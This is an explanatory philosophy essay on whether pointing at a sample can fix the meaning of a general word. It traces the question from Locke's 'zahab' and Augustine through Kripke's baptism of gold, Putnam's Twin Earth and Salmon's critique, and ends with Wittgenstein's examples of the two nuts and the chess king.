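# Ostensive definition and the baptism model of reference: can pointing at an object fix the meaning of a general word?

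## What defining a word by pointing is meant to achieve

Ostensive definition means explaining a word by pointing at an example and saying the word. One person points at an animal and says "this is a cat", and the listener should then know what "cat" means. Parents explain words to children this way, and travellers rely on it with people whose language they do not speak. It also helps with words such as "sepia", which are hard to explain to someone who has never seen the colour. The British logician William Ernest Johnson introduced the name "ostensive definition" in the early twentieth century, but philosophers had discussed the practice since antiquity.

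Defining a word by pointing interested philosophers because it seems to be where words connect with things. The difficulty is that someone defining "cat" this way points at one animal, while the word applies to every cat, including those that died a thousand years ago and those not yet born.

### Classifying, naming and teaching

The sentence "this is a cat" has two different uses. One is to classify an animal, as someone at an animal shelter does when sorting new arrivals. The speaker and hearer both already know the word, and the hearer learns a fact about the animal. If the animal is a fox cub, the speaker has said something false.

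A speaker can also use the sentence to introduce the word. Suppose nobody has ever used the sound "cat", and a woman attaches it to the animal in front of her. If that animal is a fox cub, she has made no mistake, because there was no earlier standard for what counts as a cat. "Cat" is then a word for foxes, or for whatever else she has managed to name.

Most everyday cases are mixed. A parent who tells a small child "this is a cat" is classifying the animal with an established word, and can get it wrong, but the word is new to the child. Because people use the same words and gesture in all these situations, discussions of ostensive definition often fail to distinguish three tasks that need separate treatment.

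One purpose of defining a word by pointing is to give the word its first meaning. The definition succeeds if it determines, at least in most cases, which things the word is true of, including things that nobody present has seen. It does not require a pupil, so a solitary explorer could do it.

Teaching an existing word is different because other people's usage already sets the standard. The teaching succeeds if the learner comes to apply the word to the same things other people do. The learner can make mistakes, and others can correct them. A lucky guess about what the word means is as good as a well-founded one, as long as the learner's use continues to match everyone else's.

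Defining a word by pointing is also meant to keep its meaning fixed over time. If this works, people who use the word a century later are still talking about the same things, so when they stop applying it to some animal, they are correcting an old error rather than changing what the word means.

Evidence about one job does not apply to another without further argument. If a child picks up "cat" after two or three showings, that is good evidence that children guess well what adults mean, but it does not show what gave the adults' word its meaning. Likewise, a complete account of how the explorer's word got its meaning would not explain how her children learn it.

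### The vocabulary of the problem

"Cat" is a general term, a word that applies to many things, while "Felix", the name of one cat, is a proper name. The seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke argued that a language needs general terms because nobody could remember a separate name for every sheep and every crow. Such names would also be useless in conversation, since a hearer who had never met a particular crow would not understand its name.

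The extension of a general term is everything the term is true of, so the extension of "cat" is all cats. Its intension is the condition a thing must meet to belong to the extension. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" may well have the same extension, but their intensions differ because having a heart and having kidneys are different conditions. Sometimes a speaker can explain a term by listing its extension, as with "the seven deadly sins". A list can't explain "prime minister", because nobody knows who the future prime ministers are. The same is true of "cat", so an explanation of the word has to convey an unlimited extension without listing its members.

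A sortal is a word, such as "animal" or "liquid", that specifies what sort of thing the speaker means and what counts as the same thing of that sort. Locke coined the term from "sort". Using the sortal "animal", a person can count the animals in a basket and recognise the same animal the next day. "Red" is a general term but not a sortal, because it doesn't determine how many red things there are in a red coat with sleeves, buttons and threads.

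A natural kind is a grouping that exists in nature whether or not anyone names it. Gold and tigers are the usual examples. Weeds are not a natural kind, because which plants count as weeds depends on what gardeners want.

Descriptivism is the view that a word refers to whatever fits the description its users associate with it. On this view, if speakers associate "gold" with the description "heavy, yellow metal that a smith can hammer into sheets", the word applies to everything that fits that description and to nothing else.

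When someone points at an object and says "this", the demonstrative picks out one particular. A general word covers other particulars too, and nothing about the one pointed at settles which.

The animal on the mat is a cat, a tabby, a mammal, a pet and a thing on a mat, and each of these descriptions also applies to a different set of other things. In a room with ten things in it, a new word could have any of 1,024 extensions, including the empty one. If a speaker points at one of the ten things and applies the word to it, 512 of those extensions still fit. With *n* things in the room, there are 2ⁿ possible extensions before the pointing and 2ⁿ⁻¹ after it, so one act of pointing removes exactly half of the candidates, whatever *n* is. Most of the remaining extensions are arbitrary sets that no human being would think of, but that is because of how human beings think, not because of anything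 in the gesture.

### Why verbal definitions have to end

Pointing leaves much open, but the classical argument against relying on verbal definitions alone is that they cannot go on for ever. A verbal definition helps only someone who understands the words in it. Those words may be defined in further words, and Locke asked of this series, "where at last should we stop?" Because a language has a finite number of words, anyone who looks up each word in a definition, and then each word in those definitions, must eventually reach a word with no definition or return to one already looked up. A dictionary that defines every word it contains is therefore circular, and only a reader who already knows part of the language can learn other words from it.

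Locke thought that verbal definition stops at the names of what he called simple ideas, such as the taste of pineapple or the colour scarlet. A verbal definition, as he understood it, lists the parts of a complex idea, and a simple idea has no parts to list. He told of a studious blind man who announced that he finally understood "scarlet" and said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke concluded that the only way to teach such a word is to present the thing itself to the learner's senses. The name of a complex idea, however, can be taught in words. Someone who knows the colours but has never seen a rainbow can learn "rainbow" from a description of its shape and the order of its bands.

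This makes Locke's argument narrower than it looks. He observed that people usually teach children words such as "cat", "dog", "milk" and "white" by showing them the thing and repeating its name. But by his own theory, only a word like "white" has to be taught this way. The idea of a cat is complex, so a patient teacher could define "cat" in words for any pupil who already knew the names of its qualities.

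Bertrand Russell, writing in the 1940s, gave pointing a larger role. He described a basic language in which each word means a sensible object or a set of such objects, so that saying the word by itself asserts that such an object is present. He held that every scientific term has either a verbal or an ostensive definition. Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, had claimed in 1928 that science could in principle single out every object in its domain by description alone, without ostensive definitions. Russell rejected this because he thought that empirical knowledge has to start from what is present to somebody's experience.

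Russell's example is a castaway on the coast of Normandy who knows no French. Hungry, he enters a farmhouse, sees bread on the table and points at it with a questioning look. The farmer says "pain". The castaway provisionally concludes that this is the French for "bread", and grows more confident when he points at other food and does not hear the same word. Russell argued that the first lessons have to work this way because neither man knows the other's language.

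The example is convincing as an account of teaching. The farmer's word already has its meaning, and the castaway already has the concept of bread, the habit of asking for names and a fair idea of what a host is likely to say to a hungry man. The story does not explain how "pain" came to cover all bread in the first place. Similarly, the regress argument proves that some words get their meaning without verbal definition, but not that they get it from pointing, since practice, correction and inborn ways of grouping things could all contribute.

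### Augustine on learning words and on showing things

The best-known description of learning to speak is some fifteen centuries older than Russell's. In *Confessions*, Augustine reports that his elders had no set method for teaching him words, though they later had one for teaching him letters. When he saw them name a thing and move towards it, he gathered that the sound was the thing's name. He could tell what they meant from their faces, glances, movements and the tone of voice that shows whether people want a thing or wish to avoid it. He calls these signs "the natural language of all nations". He heard the words repeatedly, in their places in sentences, and gradually worked out what they stood for. Then he trained his mouth to make the sounds and used them to express his own wishes.

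Augustine's account involves much more than pointing and making a sound. The boy already has wishes and a memory, can read other people's intentions, and divides his surroundings into things that could have names. He is also learning words that his elders have long used. Augustine takes for granted that the boy can extend a word from the object his elders moved towards to all other objects of its kind.

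Augustine knew that the step was a problem. In the dialogue *De Magistro* ("On the Teacher"), he and his son Adeodatus discuss whether anyone can show what a thing is without using words or other signs. The dialogue dates from 389, before the *Confessions*, as Gale (2022) points out in *Lacan and Augustine's De Magistro*, though readers have often taken the *Confessions* passage for a primitive early view that Augustine corrected in the dialogue. Gale adds that the passage has a theological purpose and should not be read as autobiographical memory, which makes it poor evidence about how any child learned to talk. The passage owes much of its modern fame to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who opened his *Philosophical Investigations* with it as a picture of language to argue against.

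In the dialogue's example, someone asks what walking is, and the teacher gets up and walks. Noone explains in a lecture on the dialogue that the teacher must not already be walking when asked, because he would have to change what he was doing to answer, and the learner would take the change for the meaning. If he sped up, for instance, he would seem to be demonstrating hurrying. Adeodatus worries that even if the teacher starts from rest, the learner will think walking means only the amount of walking the teacher did, or only that style of it.

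Augustine answers with a story in which a man who knows nothing of bird-catching learns what it is by watching a bird-catcher at work, without anyone giving him a sign. Adeodatus objects that this example is no better than the one about walking, because the onlooker has not seen the whole of bird-catching. Augustine replies that an intelligent enough onlooker will recognise the whole craft from the part he saw. Adeodatus agrees, and grants that such a learner could also grasp all of walking from a few steps.

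Saying that a clever person can get from a few steps to all walking explains little, because it leaves out how the person does it. Nawar (2015), in *Augustine on the Varieties of Understanding*, remarks that neither speaker asks how the learner's intelligence resolves the original difficulty.

Nawar also disputes the common reading on which these passages anticipate Wittgenstein's point that ostensive definitions are ambiguous. In the two examples, nobody points, names anything or explains a word, and the learner wants to know what walking is, not what "walking" means. This seems right about the text, and it brings out an assumption that the classical picture depends on. In the dialogue, Augustine holds that a person must know what a head is before he can learn what "head" means. If so, pointing only links a new sound to a concept that the learner has already formed by looking. But the original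 difficulty then applies to forming the concept, since the learner must still have got from the heads he has seen to a concept that covers all heads.

### Locke's Adam and the glittering metal

Locke tried to describe that step. He held that words stand for ideas in the speaker's mind, and that a word is general when it stands for a general idea. On his account, a child's first ideas are of individuals, and "nurse" and "mamma" at first name two women. Later the child notices that many other creatures resemble them. It forms a general idea by leaving out what is peculiar to each individual, such as Peter or Mary, and keeping what they all share. It attaches the word "man" to this idea, and the word then applies to whatever conforms to it. This account is an ancestor of descriptivism, but it uses an idea where descriptivism uses a description.

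He applied the theory to an imaginary first naming. One of Adam's children finds a glittering substance in the mountains and brings it home. Adam examines it, finds it hard, bright yellow and very heavy, and gives the name "zahab" to all substances with these qualities. The sample determines the word's extension only indirectly, by supplying the list of qualities that another substance must have to count as zahab.

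Locke compared this with two words that Adam invents without any sample, "kinneah" for a husband's suspicion of his wife and "niouph" for her infidelity. Adam coins them because he wrongly believes that Lamech suspects his wife Adah. Lamech is actually gloomy because he has killed a man, but the words keep their meanings because Adam made up the standard himself, and it does not depend on any fact about Lamech. His descendants, who find the words already in use, have to bring their ideas into line with other people's, and may fail. For "zahab", even Adam has to meet a standard that he did not make, because he wants his idea to match the stuff in his hand.

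In Locke's example, Adam beats the substance with flints and finds that it bends without breaking. Further trials show that it melts but does not waste away in fire. If he adds these qualities to the list that defines "zahab", the word's meaning changes with every experiment, and two people who have made different experiments mean different things by it. If he leaves them out, he needs a reason for including yellowness but not ductility, and Locke could see none. Someone who counts malleability as part of the idea of gold and someone who does not will disagree about whether a brittle yellow lump is gold, and on Locke's theory each is right about his own word. A list of qualities can therefore give "zahab" a first meaning, but it is a poor way to keep that meaning fixed as people learn more about the metal.

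Locke noted that speakers suppose a substance has a "real essence", an inner constitution that produces all its qualities, and let the name stand for anything with that constitution, whatever it turns out to be. He thought this supposition useless, because people who do not know the real essence of gold cannot tell which pieces of matter have it, and so cannot tell what is gold. His objection concerns what speakers can know, but a word might have a definite extension even if nobody could yet say where its boundary lay. In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam built their account of kind words on that possibility.

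## Kripke's and Putnam's procedure for naming a kind from a sample

In *Naming and Necessity*, based on lectures he gave in January 1970, Kripke (1980) argued that words such as "gold" and "tiger" are much closer to proper names than philosophers had supposed. The nineteenth-century English philosopher John Stuart Mill held that a proper name stands for its bearer and has no descriptive content, but that a general name does have such content. For example, he thought "human being" applies to whatever is rational, is an animal and has certain physical features. The logicians Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell accepted Mill's account of general names but held that proper names have descriptive content too. Kripke thought Mill was more or less right about proper names but wrong about general names such as "cow" and "tiger".

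By 1970 many philosophers had loosened Mill's account, holding that a thing needs only enough of the properties in a cluster to belong to a kind, so a tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger. Kripke rejected this version too, though he allowed that some general words, such as "foolish" and "fat", may simply express properties.

### Blue gold and demon cats

Immanuel Kant used "gold is a yellow metal" as an example of something a person can know just by analysing the concept of gold. Kripke asks whether people could discover that gold is not yellow. He imagines that gold is really blue but looks yellow because of an optical illusion, caused by peculiar properties of the air in South Africa, Russia and other places with gold mines. He thinks newspapers would then report that gold has turned out to be blue, not that gold does not exist.

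A thing can have all the familiar marks of a kind without belonging to it. Iron pyrites, or "fool's gold", looks like gold to the untrained eye but is a different substance. If explorers found animals that looked exactly like tigers but were reptiles inside, Kripke says, people would conclude that these were not tigers. And if the first explorers had misjudged everything about real tigers, including their stripes and the number of their legs, the animals would still be tigers. The usual marks are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for membership, whether we require all of them or only a cluster.

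Kripke's most extreme case adapts one from Putnam, who imagined in 1962 that cats might turn out to be automata. Kripke supposes that they turn out to be demons planted by a magician. He says people should then conclude that cats are not animals, rather than that there are no cats. In his view, the original concept of a cat is "that kind of thing", where examples identify the kind.

*Is Semantics Possible?* (Putnam 1970) argues that the traditional definitions fail even when repaired. A lemon cannot be defined as a fruit with yellow peel and a tart taste, since a green lemon is still a lemon. Defining it as a member of a natural kind whose *normal* members are yellow and tart also fails, because the lemons people know might all be diseased specimens of a fruit that is normally blue, and they would still be lemons. A further repair requires only that people once *believed* the normal members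 to be yellow and tart. If people long ago had known only a few freak oranges that looked and tasted just like lemons, and had taken them to be normal, this definition would make every orange today a lemon.

These arguments depend on judgements about what people would say, and not everyone shares those judgements. The philosopher Jerrold Katz held that if the creatures we call cats turned out to be robots, we should conclude that there are no cats. Putnam replied that people would naturally say this if they had been hallucinating cats all along, but in the robot case the creatures still exist and people can still point at them. The reply is persuasive for "cat", and it shows how Kripke and Putnam replaced the list of properties with the examples themselves.

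### The baptism of gold

To explain how examples could fix a word's meaning, Kripke imagines a baptism, the act that first attaches a word to a thing or kind. Someone has a number of items in view, the sample, and stipulates that "gold" names the substance that all of them, or "almost all", consist of. Kripke admits that the scene is artificial. Different people may have discovered gold independently, and it may be hard to say which pieces made up the original sample, but he doubts that such complications would change his account much.

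Locke's Adam also began with a sample, but he used it to draw up a list of qualities, which became the standard for "zahab". Kripke's baptiser keeps the sample itself as the standard. She still uses colour and weight to recognise new pieces, but later research may show that the sample never had one of these properties, or that other gold lacks it, for example because some gold is white.

This removes Locke's difficulty that every new experiment on gold seemed to change the meaning of its name. When chemists found that gold is the element with atomic number 79, they learned something about a substance that the word already stood for. Kripke says that the biologists who denied that whales are fish likewise corrected the layman's opinion without needing to change his concept.

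The baptiser's sentence is unusual because it is *a priori* but not *necessary*. A truth is a priori if a person can know it without investigating the world, and necessary if things could not have been otherwise. The baptiser knows without testing the items that gold, if there is such a substance, is the substance of almost all of them, because she has just stipulated that this is what "gold" stands for. But the sentence is not necessary, because gold could have existed elsewhere even if these items had never formed. Kripke compares this to defining the metre as the length of a certain stick. Whoever adopts the definition knows a priori that the stick is a metre long, although the stick could have been longer.

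So the sample fixes what "gold" refers to without becoming part of what it means. Kripke calls such a word a "rigid designator", which means that it picks out the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists, and never picks out anything else. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. "Aristotle" is rigid, because anyone who wonders what would have happened if Aristotle had died in infancy is still talking about Aristotle. The description "the last great philosopher of antiquity" isn't rigid, because someone else could have fitted it. Kripke holds that "gold" also stands for the same substance in every world, including worlds where that substance is blue or where nobody digs it up.

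People could have discovered that cats were demons. They found instead that cats are animals, and Kripke argues that, because "cat" refers rigidly, this truth is necessary, though nobody could know it a priori. If little demons had prowled the world in place of these animals, they would have been demons in the form of cats, and "cat" as we use it would not apply to them. Likewise, if all the gold mines had contained pyrites, something else would have lain where the gold now lies, but gold would not have been a compound.

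An obvious objection is that if gold could have *turned out* to be a compound, it could have *been* one. Kripke replies that the first claim is loosely put. Strictly speaking, people with exactly the same evidence as the first gold miners could have had a compound in front of them. They would have called it "gold", but it would not have been the substance we call by that name.

### When the sample is mixed

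The baptism includes the words "almost all" because a real sample may contain items of another kind. Suppose the baptiser has 100 nuggets in front of her, 96 of gold and 4 of pyrites, and cannot tell them apart. Kripke says that people will reject a small number of deviant items as not really gold. The word therefore applies to the 96 and to everything else of that substance, and it never applied to the other 4, even though she pointed at them while introducing it. A baptiser can be wrong about some members of a large enough sample, but not about a single animal that she uses as the whole sample.

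Now suppose that 50 nuggets are gold and 50 are pyrites. No single substance makes up almost all of the sample, so the definition picks out no substance. Kripke says that people who discover this may declare that there are two kinds of gold, drop the word, or react in some other way. He does not say which reaction would be correct.

Kripke also doesn't say what proportion of a sample counts as "almost all", so it is unclear whether 80 nuggets out of 100 would be enough, or 65. He remarks that "gold" is as vague as the notion of "same kind" and that this seldom matters in practice, but "almost all" adds a further vagueness. This does the theory little harm as long as most samples that people actually name are close to uniform. If a sample is evenly mixed, however, the baptism doesn't give the word a definite extension, and people have to settle it later.

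Jade is a real example of a mixed sample. Putnam pointed out that the name covers two minerals with the same texture but very different chemistry. Jadeite contains sodium and aluminium, while nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron. English speakers went on calling both jade.

A word may fail to name a kind even when the sample is uniform. Suppose that 100 nuggets are all gold and that gold already has a name, but a faulty instrument persuades the finders that the nuggets have a property no gold has. They announce a new metal, "aurine". Kripke says that in a case of this form we would surely say that the new kind does not exist. But if nobody had identified gold before, we might well say that aurine did exist and that its discoverers were wrong about one of its properties. The two versions differ only in what people had already named, so the result of a baptism can depend on more than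 the sample and the words used.

### Twin Earth and the glass of water

Putnam came to similar conclusions independently. His best-known argument, which Raatikainen's *Theories of Reference* calls a powerful argument from ignorance, dates from the mid-1970s and concerns an imaginary planet called Twin Earth. The planet is just like Earth except that its lakes and rivers contain, instead of H₂O, a liquid with a long and complicated formula that Putnam shortened to XYZ. This liquid looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the English-speaking inhabitants call it "water". Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that the word meant the same on both planets, but after analysing the liquid they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

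Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, when no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth and has an exact counterpart on Twin Earth, who shares his thoughts, feelings and beliefs about what each calls "water". According to Putnam, even then Oscar's word applied only to H₂O and his counterpart's only to XYZ.

Briscoe (2006), in *Individualism, Externalism and Idiolectical Meaning*, describes two assumptions that Putnam thought could not both be true. The first is that knowing a word's meaning consists in being in a certain psychological state, which a person could be in whatever their surroundings were like. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension. Together they imply that two people in the same psychological state must apply a word to the same things, but Oscar and his counterpart do not. Putnam kept the second assumption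 and concluded that the two men meant different things by "water" although nothing in their minds differed.

A sceptic can answer that in 1750 the word applied to both liquids, and that chemists later narrowed it. Putnam replies by describing what people do when they explain "water" by pointing.

Putnam's speaker points at a glass of water and says "this (liquid) is water". Putnam called the word in brackets a marker, which the speaker can say or leave understood. Other examples are "this (animal) is a tiger" and "this (fruit) is a lemon". Without a marker, "water" could just as well name the glass, or transparency. With the marker, the speaker makes "water" apply to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. The word "substance" plays the same role in Kripke's baptism. So neither man held that a gesture alone can define a general word. A sample belongs to many kinds, and whether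 a marker is enough to single out one of them is a further question, which later writers call the qua problem.

The story of the demon cats also raises a problem for markers. If someone introduces "cat" by saying "this (animal) is a cat", and the creature is a demon, the marker is false of it. Kripke deals with a parallel case in a note on the English philosopher Peter Geach, who argued that anyone naming an object by pointing must add a sortal, as in "this man". Kripke answers that such a word can make clear what the speaker is pointing at and still be false of it. For example, Lot may have named his guests believing they were men, when they were angels. Kripke suggests that Geach would do better with more cautious sortals. For the cats, "creature" would be safer than "animal".

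Putnam's definition depends on the empirical presupposition that the liquid in the glass is the same liquid as most of the stuff that the speaker and other people have called "water". If the glass contains gin, the presupposition is false, and the speaker would not want anyone to accept the definition. Putnam therefore called being the same liquid as the stuff in the glass a "defeasible" condition, which is necessary and sufficient for being water only if the presupposition holds. If it does not, "fallback" conditions apply instead.

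Putnam described some cases in which a sample has no single underlying structure, but he gave no ordered list of fallbacks. If the stuff people call "water" had turned out to have no common structure, having enough of the familiar surface properties would have been sufficient for being water. If H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water, much as there are two kinds of jade. He also noted that some diseases, such as tuberculosis, turned out to have a single underlying cause, while in others the typical cases share only their symptoms. A speaker doesn't need to know in advance which of these situations she is in.

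The gin example also shows that Putnam's speaker is explaining an existing word rather than naming a kind for the first time. Pointing at gin is a mistake only because other people already use "water" for something else. The glass is a specimen of a much larger body of stuff, which sets the standard. Kripke's baptiser has no earlier usage to get wrong, and the items in front of her are the standard. Both scenes use the same rule for extending a word from a sample.

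### The rule in common

The rule can be written as a formula. Let *F* be the new word, *s* the sample, *w* any possible world and @ the actual world. Then:

*x* is *F* in *w* ⇔ *x*, as it is in *w*, bears the same-kind relation to *s*, as it is in @.

For "water", the same-kind relation is being the same liquid, which Putnam wrote as "same L". His test was whether two samples share the important physical properties. The procedure still needs a separate account of which properties count as important and, more generally, of what counts as the same kind.

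The formula's standard for water is what the sample is in the actual world. Suppose that in another world the same glass stands on the same table but contains XYZ. XYZ is not water in that world or any other, because the standard is what the glass actually contains. If the standard were instead whatever the glass contains in each world, XYZ would be water in that one. Salmon, in *How Things Have to Be*, points out that Putnam's own symbols obscured this. Read strictly, they require the liquid in the glass to be water in every world under discussion, although only what it is in the actual world matters.

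Putnam compared "water" with words like "I" and "here", whose reference depends on who is speaking and where. He said that "water" has an unnoticed component of this sort, since it applies to whatever is the same liquid as the water *around here*. Briscoe reconstructs the idea in terms of the speaker's intentions. If a kind is present in her surroundings and its typical instances share an underlying structure, she can refer to that kind just by intending to apply the word to all and only the things with that structure, whatever it is.

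This partly answers Locke's complaint that a name for an unknown inner constitution would be useless. Nobody in 1750 knew the structure of water, but people still sorted liquids well enough by look and taste, and they could intend "water" to apply to whatever had the same structure as their samples. The formula assumes that ordinary speakers have such an intention, but whether they do is a factual question.

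Putnam said that the rigidity of "water" follows from its ostensive definition. Salmon once agreed but later concluded that it does not, since general words can be non-rigid. His example is "earthliquid", short for "the liquid that covers most of the Earth's surface", which picks out water in our world and methane in a world with methane seas. The ostensive definition determines which samples count as water in each world, which is not quite the same as determining what the word "water" names. To get rigidity, one has to strengthen the definition so that "water" names, in every world, the liquid that is actually in the glass.

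### Why pointing does not reveal essences

Kripke and Putnam both concluded that water could not have been anything other than H₂O. Their conclusion can look like a free gift from the theory of language: someone points at a glass, a chemist analyses the contents, and out comes a truth about the essence of water, meaning a property it could not have lacked. Salmon shows that the argument needs three premises:

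1. Something is water, in any possible world, if and only if it is a sample of the liquid that is actually in this glass.
2. The liquid in this glass consists of H₂O.
3. If any sample of a liquid has a certain chemical composition, then every sample of that liquid has it in every possible world.

It follows that every sample of water, in every possible world, is H₂O. Premise 1 comes from the definition of the word, and premise 2 comes from chemistry. Premise 3 is a claim about the essences of liquids, and neither pointing nor chemistry provides it. A philosopher who thinks the same liquid could have had a different composition will reject premise 3 but can still accept everything Putnam said about the word.

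The "Earthliquid" example shows why the missing premise matters. We discovered that water covers most of the Earth's surface, just as we discovered its composition, but nobody concludes that water had to cover most of the Earth's surface. To treat composition differently, one must already believe that a liquid's composition, unlike its location, is essential to it.

Salmon (1979) originally made this criticism in *How Not to Derive Essentialism from the Theory of Reference*, where he mainly discussed tables. In a footnote, Kripke had argued that a table made from one block of wood could not have been made from a different block. Suppose that table B is made from block A, and that somebody also makes a table D from block C. B and D are two tables, and two things could not have been one, so D would not have been B even if nobody had made a table from A. Salmon replied that this proves only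 that *D* could not have been B. To show that *no* table made from C could have been B, one must add that any table made from C would have been D, which is already a claim about the essence of tables. He noted that the argument would need a similar addition if it were applied to substances and their chemical structure.

Other philosophers have tried to do without the extra premise. As Salmon reports, Penelope Mackie and Scott Soames suggest defining "water" to apply to whatever has this sample's composition, or the properties that explain its behaviour. The conclusion then follows from premise 2 alone. Salmon objects that this defines a different word, which he calls "waterchemistry". Whatever has a given composition trivially has that composition. People who point at a glass of water are naming a liquid, and it remains an open question whether that liquid could have had another composition.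 *On Deriving Essentialism from the Theory of Reference* acknowledges that Salmon's view is fairly widely shared, but argues that facts about kind words, together with general assumptions about reference and ordinary empirical assumptions, can explain the necessity.

Kripke wrote in his preface that he had not meant the footnote as a rigorous proof of essentialism from the theory of reference alone. Salmon's point seems logically right, but it does less damage to ostensive definition than it may appear to. A first naming has to determine which actual things a word applies to, and what water would have been like in other possible worlds does not matter for that. But the baptiser still needs an answer to what makes two actual samples the same liquid, and her gesture does not provide it.

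### Heat, yellow and pencils

Kripke applied the account to heat as well as to substances and animals. He says heat is whatever people sense by means of a certain sensation. The sensation fixes the reference of "heat", as a collection of nuggets does for "gold", but it is not part of what heat is. If people had had different nerves, so that light gave them the same sensation, light would still not have been heat.

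Kripke is more hesitant about "yellow". He lists it among the words that may simply express properties, but says in a note that it resembles the names of kinds. He thinks it refers to the visible property of objects that causes them to look yellow in normal conditions, and that physicists can investigate what that property is. Yellow things would still have been yellow if everyone had been blind. Locke thought that nobody could learn a colour word without the experience, and Kripke agrees that the experience matters to us. We feel that a blind man who uses "light" for the same phenomenon as everyone else may still have a different concept, but we don't much mind how another speaker came to know what "gold" refers to.

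Putnam also claimed that his account covers most nouns, including the names of artefacts. In an example he took from the American philosopher Rogers Albritton, people cut pencils open, look at them under a microscope and find nerves and organs. Later they watch pencils spawn and the offspring grow. Every pencil has always been like this, and nobody has ever manufactured one. Putnam thought that we could then say that pencils had turned out to be organisms, just as cats could have turned out to be robots. So "pencil" too would refer to whatever has the same nature as the local examples. He conceded that people might also apply the word by a simple criterion, and then say that there are no pencils. He thought that such a criterion gives nearly the whole meaning of a few words, such as "hunter", which applies to anyone who hunts.

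The philosopher Stephen Schwartz objected that artefact words work differently. Raatikainen quotes him as holding that the new theory is right about natural kinds, while "the traditional theory is correct about nominal kind terms". Members of a nominal kind share no underlying nature, only the features by which people classify them. Albritton's story is consistent with this view, because it gives pencils a common biology, so it is not surprising that their name should then behave like "tiger". Real pencils can be wooden or plastic, thick or thin, and have in common roughly their shape and what people use them for. The same-kind relation for real pencils would therefore have to be sameness of shape and use, which the person introducing the word could have described without a sample.

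Bianchi, in *Kind terms and semantic uniformity*, defends the view that nouns for natural kinds and nouns for artefacts work in the same way, and doubts that pencils lack a common nature. Marconi (2013), in *Pencils Have a Point*, argues against extending Putnam's account to artefact words in general. Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, starts from the fact that artefacts depend on human beliefs and intentions. She argues that this dependence protects people from certain kinds of ignorance and error about their own artefacts, and means that not every word for an artefact can get its reference in a purely causal way. For example, a prospector can name gold and be wrong about almost everything that makes it gold, but it is hard to see how the inventor of the corkscrew could have been equally wrong about corkscrews.

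## Making clear what is being pointed at

Putnam's "this (liquid) is water" helps only a listener who already understands "liquid". Wittgenstein (1953) had examined such helping words about twenty years earlier in *Philosophical Investigations*, but he wanted to know what a person must already know, or be able to do, before anyone can explain a word to him by pointing.

### Two nuts

Someone points at two nuts and says "That is called 'two'". Wittgenstein describes this definition of the number as "perfectly exact", yet a listener may suppose that "two" is the name of this group of nuts. Conversely, if the speaker wants to name the group, the listener may take the name for a numeral. And if the speaker points at a man and says his name, the listener may take it for the name of a colour, a race or even a point of the compass. Wittgenstein concludes that a listener can interpret any ostensive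 definition in several ways.

This ambiguity is worse than the one in the room with ten things, where we counted the possible extensions by assuming that the new word applied to things one at a time. "Two" is not true of either nut by itself, so a listener who makes that assumption has already ruled out the correct meaning before he starts choosing among the extensions.

McBride (1972), in *The Later Wittgenstein's Conception of Teaching*, distinguishes several levels at which a learner can misread the gesture. He may think the teacher is giving an order rather than naming something. He may not know which object or feature she is pointing at, or whether she is inventing a name or passing on an established one. He may also put the word in the wrong category, as when a listener takes "two" to be the name of a group of nuts.

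An obvious remedy is to name the category, as in "This number is called 'two'". Wittgenstein agrees that this sometimes prevents misunderstanding, because the listener learns from "number" what place the new word has in the language. But the listener must then understand "number", and if the speaker explains it in other words, the listener must understand those too. Pointing was supposed to end this regress, which Locke described for verbal definitions. Wittgenstein rejects the reply that there is no last definition, which he compares to denying that a road has a last house because someone could always build another.

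He accepts that pointing can still work, since the listener may make none of these mistakes. Whether the speaker needs to add "number" depends on the listener and the circumstances. The listener shows how he took the definition by how he uses the word afterwards. If the listener can fetch two spoons when asked, pointing at the nuts has worked. Likewise, someone who knows that the speaker is explaining a colour word can learn "sepia" from a sample.

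### The king in chess

In Wittgenstein's next example, someone holds up a chess piece and says "This is the king". One learner knows all the rules but has never seen a chess set. He learns from the sentence which shape goes with a role he already understands. Another learner has never studied or formulated a rule, but has picked up simple board games by watching, then harder ones, and finally chess. If he meets a set with unfamiliar shapes, he too can learn from the sentence which piece is the king, because he has mastered the game in practice.

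A teacher might instead say "This is the king" to a beginner at chess and then show him how it moves. Wittgenstein holds that the sentence defines "king" for the beginner only if he already knows what a piece in a game is, from playing other games or from watching them with understanding. Someone who had never come across a game could learn to say "king" whenever he saw that bit of carved wood, but he would not know what he was naming.

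The learner who picked up chess by watching matters most for the argument because he shows that the necessary preparation need not consist of words or rules. A person must be able to do something with a name before he can sensibly ask for one, but that can be a practical skill.

Chess suits Wittgenstein's purpose unusually well because a piece of wood is a king only if people play by certain rules. A cat would be a cat even if nobody had ever spoken, so a learner can find out a good deal about cats by looking at one, and needs less preparation for "cat" than for "king". But he still has to understand that "cat" is a word for a kind of animal and not this animal's own name, and he can't learn that from how the animal looks.

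### Attending to the colour

Wittgenstein considers the objection that the listener may need no language, and only has to know or guess whether the speaker is pointing at the shape, the colour or the number. He replies by asking the reader to point at a piece of paper, then at its shape, then at its colour, then at its number. The finger need not move. The reader will probably say that he *meant* something different each time, or that he concentrated on the colour and then on the shape. Wittgenstein asks how the reader did that.

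People do many things when they attend to a colour or a shape, but none of these things happens every time. To attend to a colour, they may cover the object's outline with a hand, stare at the object while trying to remember where they saw that blue before, or mix paints to match the sky. To attend to a shape, they may trace it or squint so that the colour blurs.

Even if the same eye movement or feeling accompanied every act of pointing to a shape, it would not settle what the word means. Suppose a speaker points at a circular object and says "That is called a 'circle'", and that his eyes always follow the outline and he always has a certain feeling when he attends to a shape. The listener may see the eye movements and even share the feeling, and still take the word to mean the colour. The misunderstanding would show if the listener were asked to point to a circle and pointed to a square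 of the same colour.

Wittgenstein compares pointing at a shape or a colour with making a move in chess. Pushing a piece across the board, with whatever thoughts and feelings, is a move only because a game is going on. Similarly, whether someone pointed at the shape or the colour depends on what happened before and after the gesture. He thinks people invent a special mental act of meaning the colour because they cannot find a bodily act to call "pointing at the colour".

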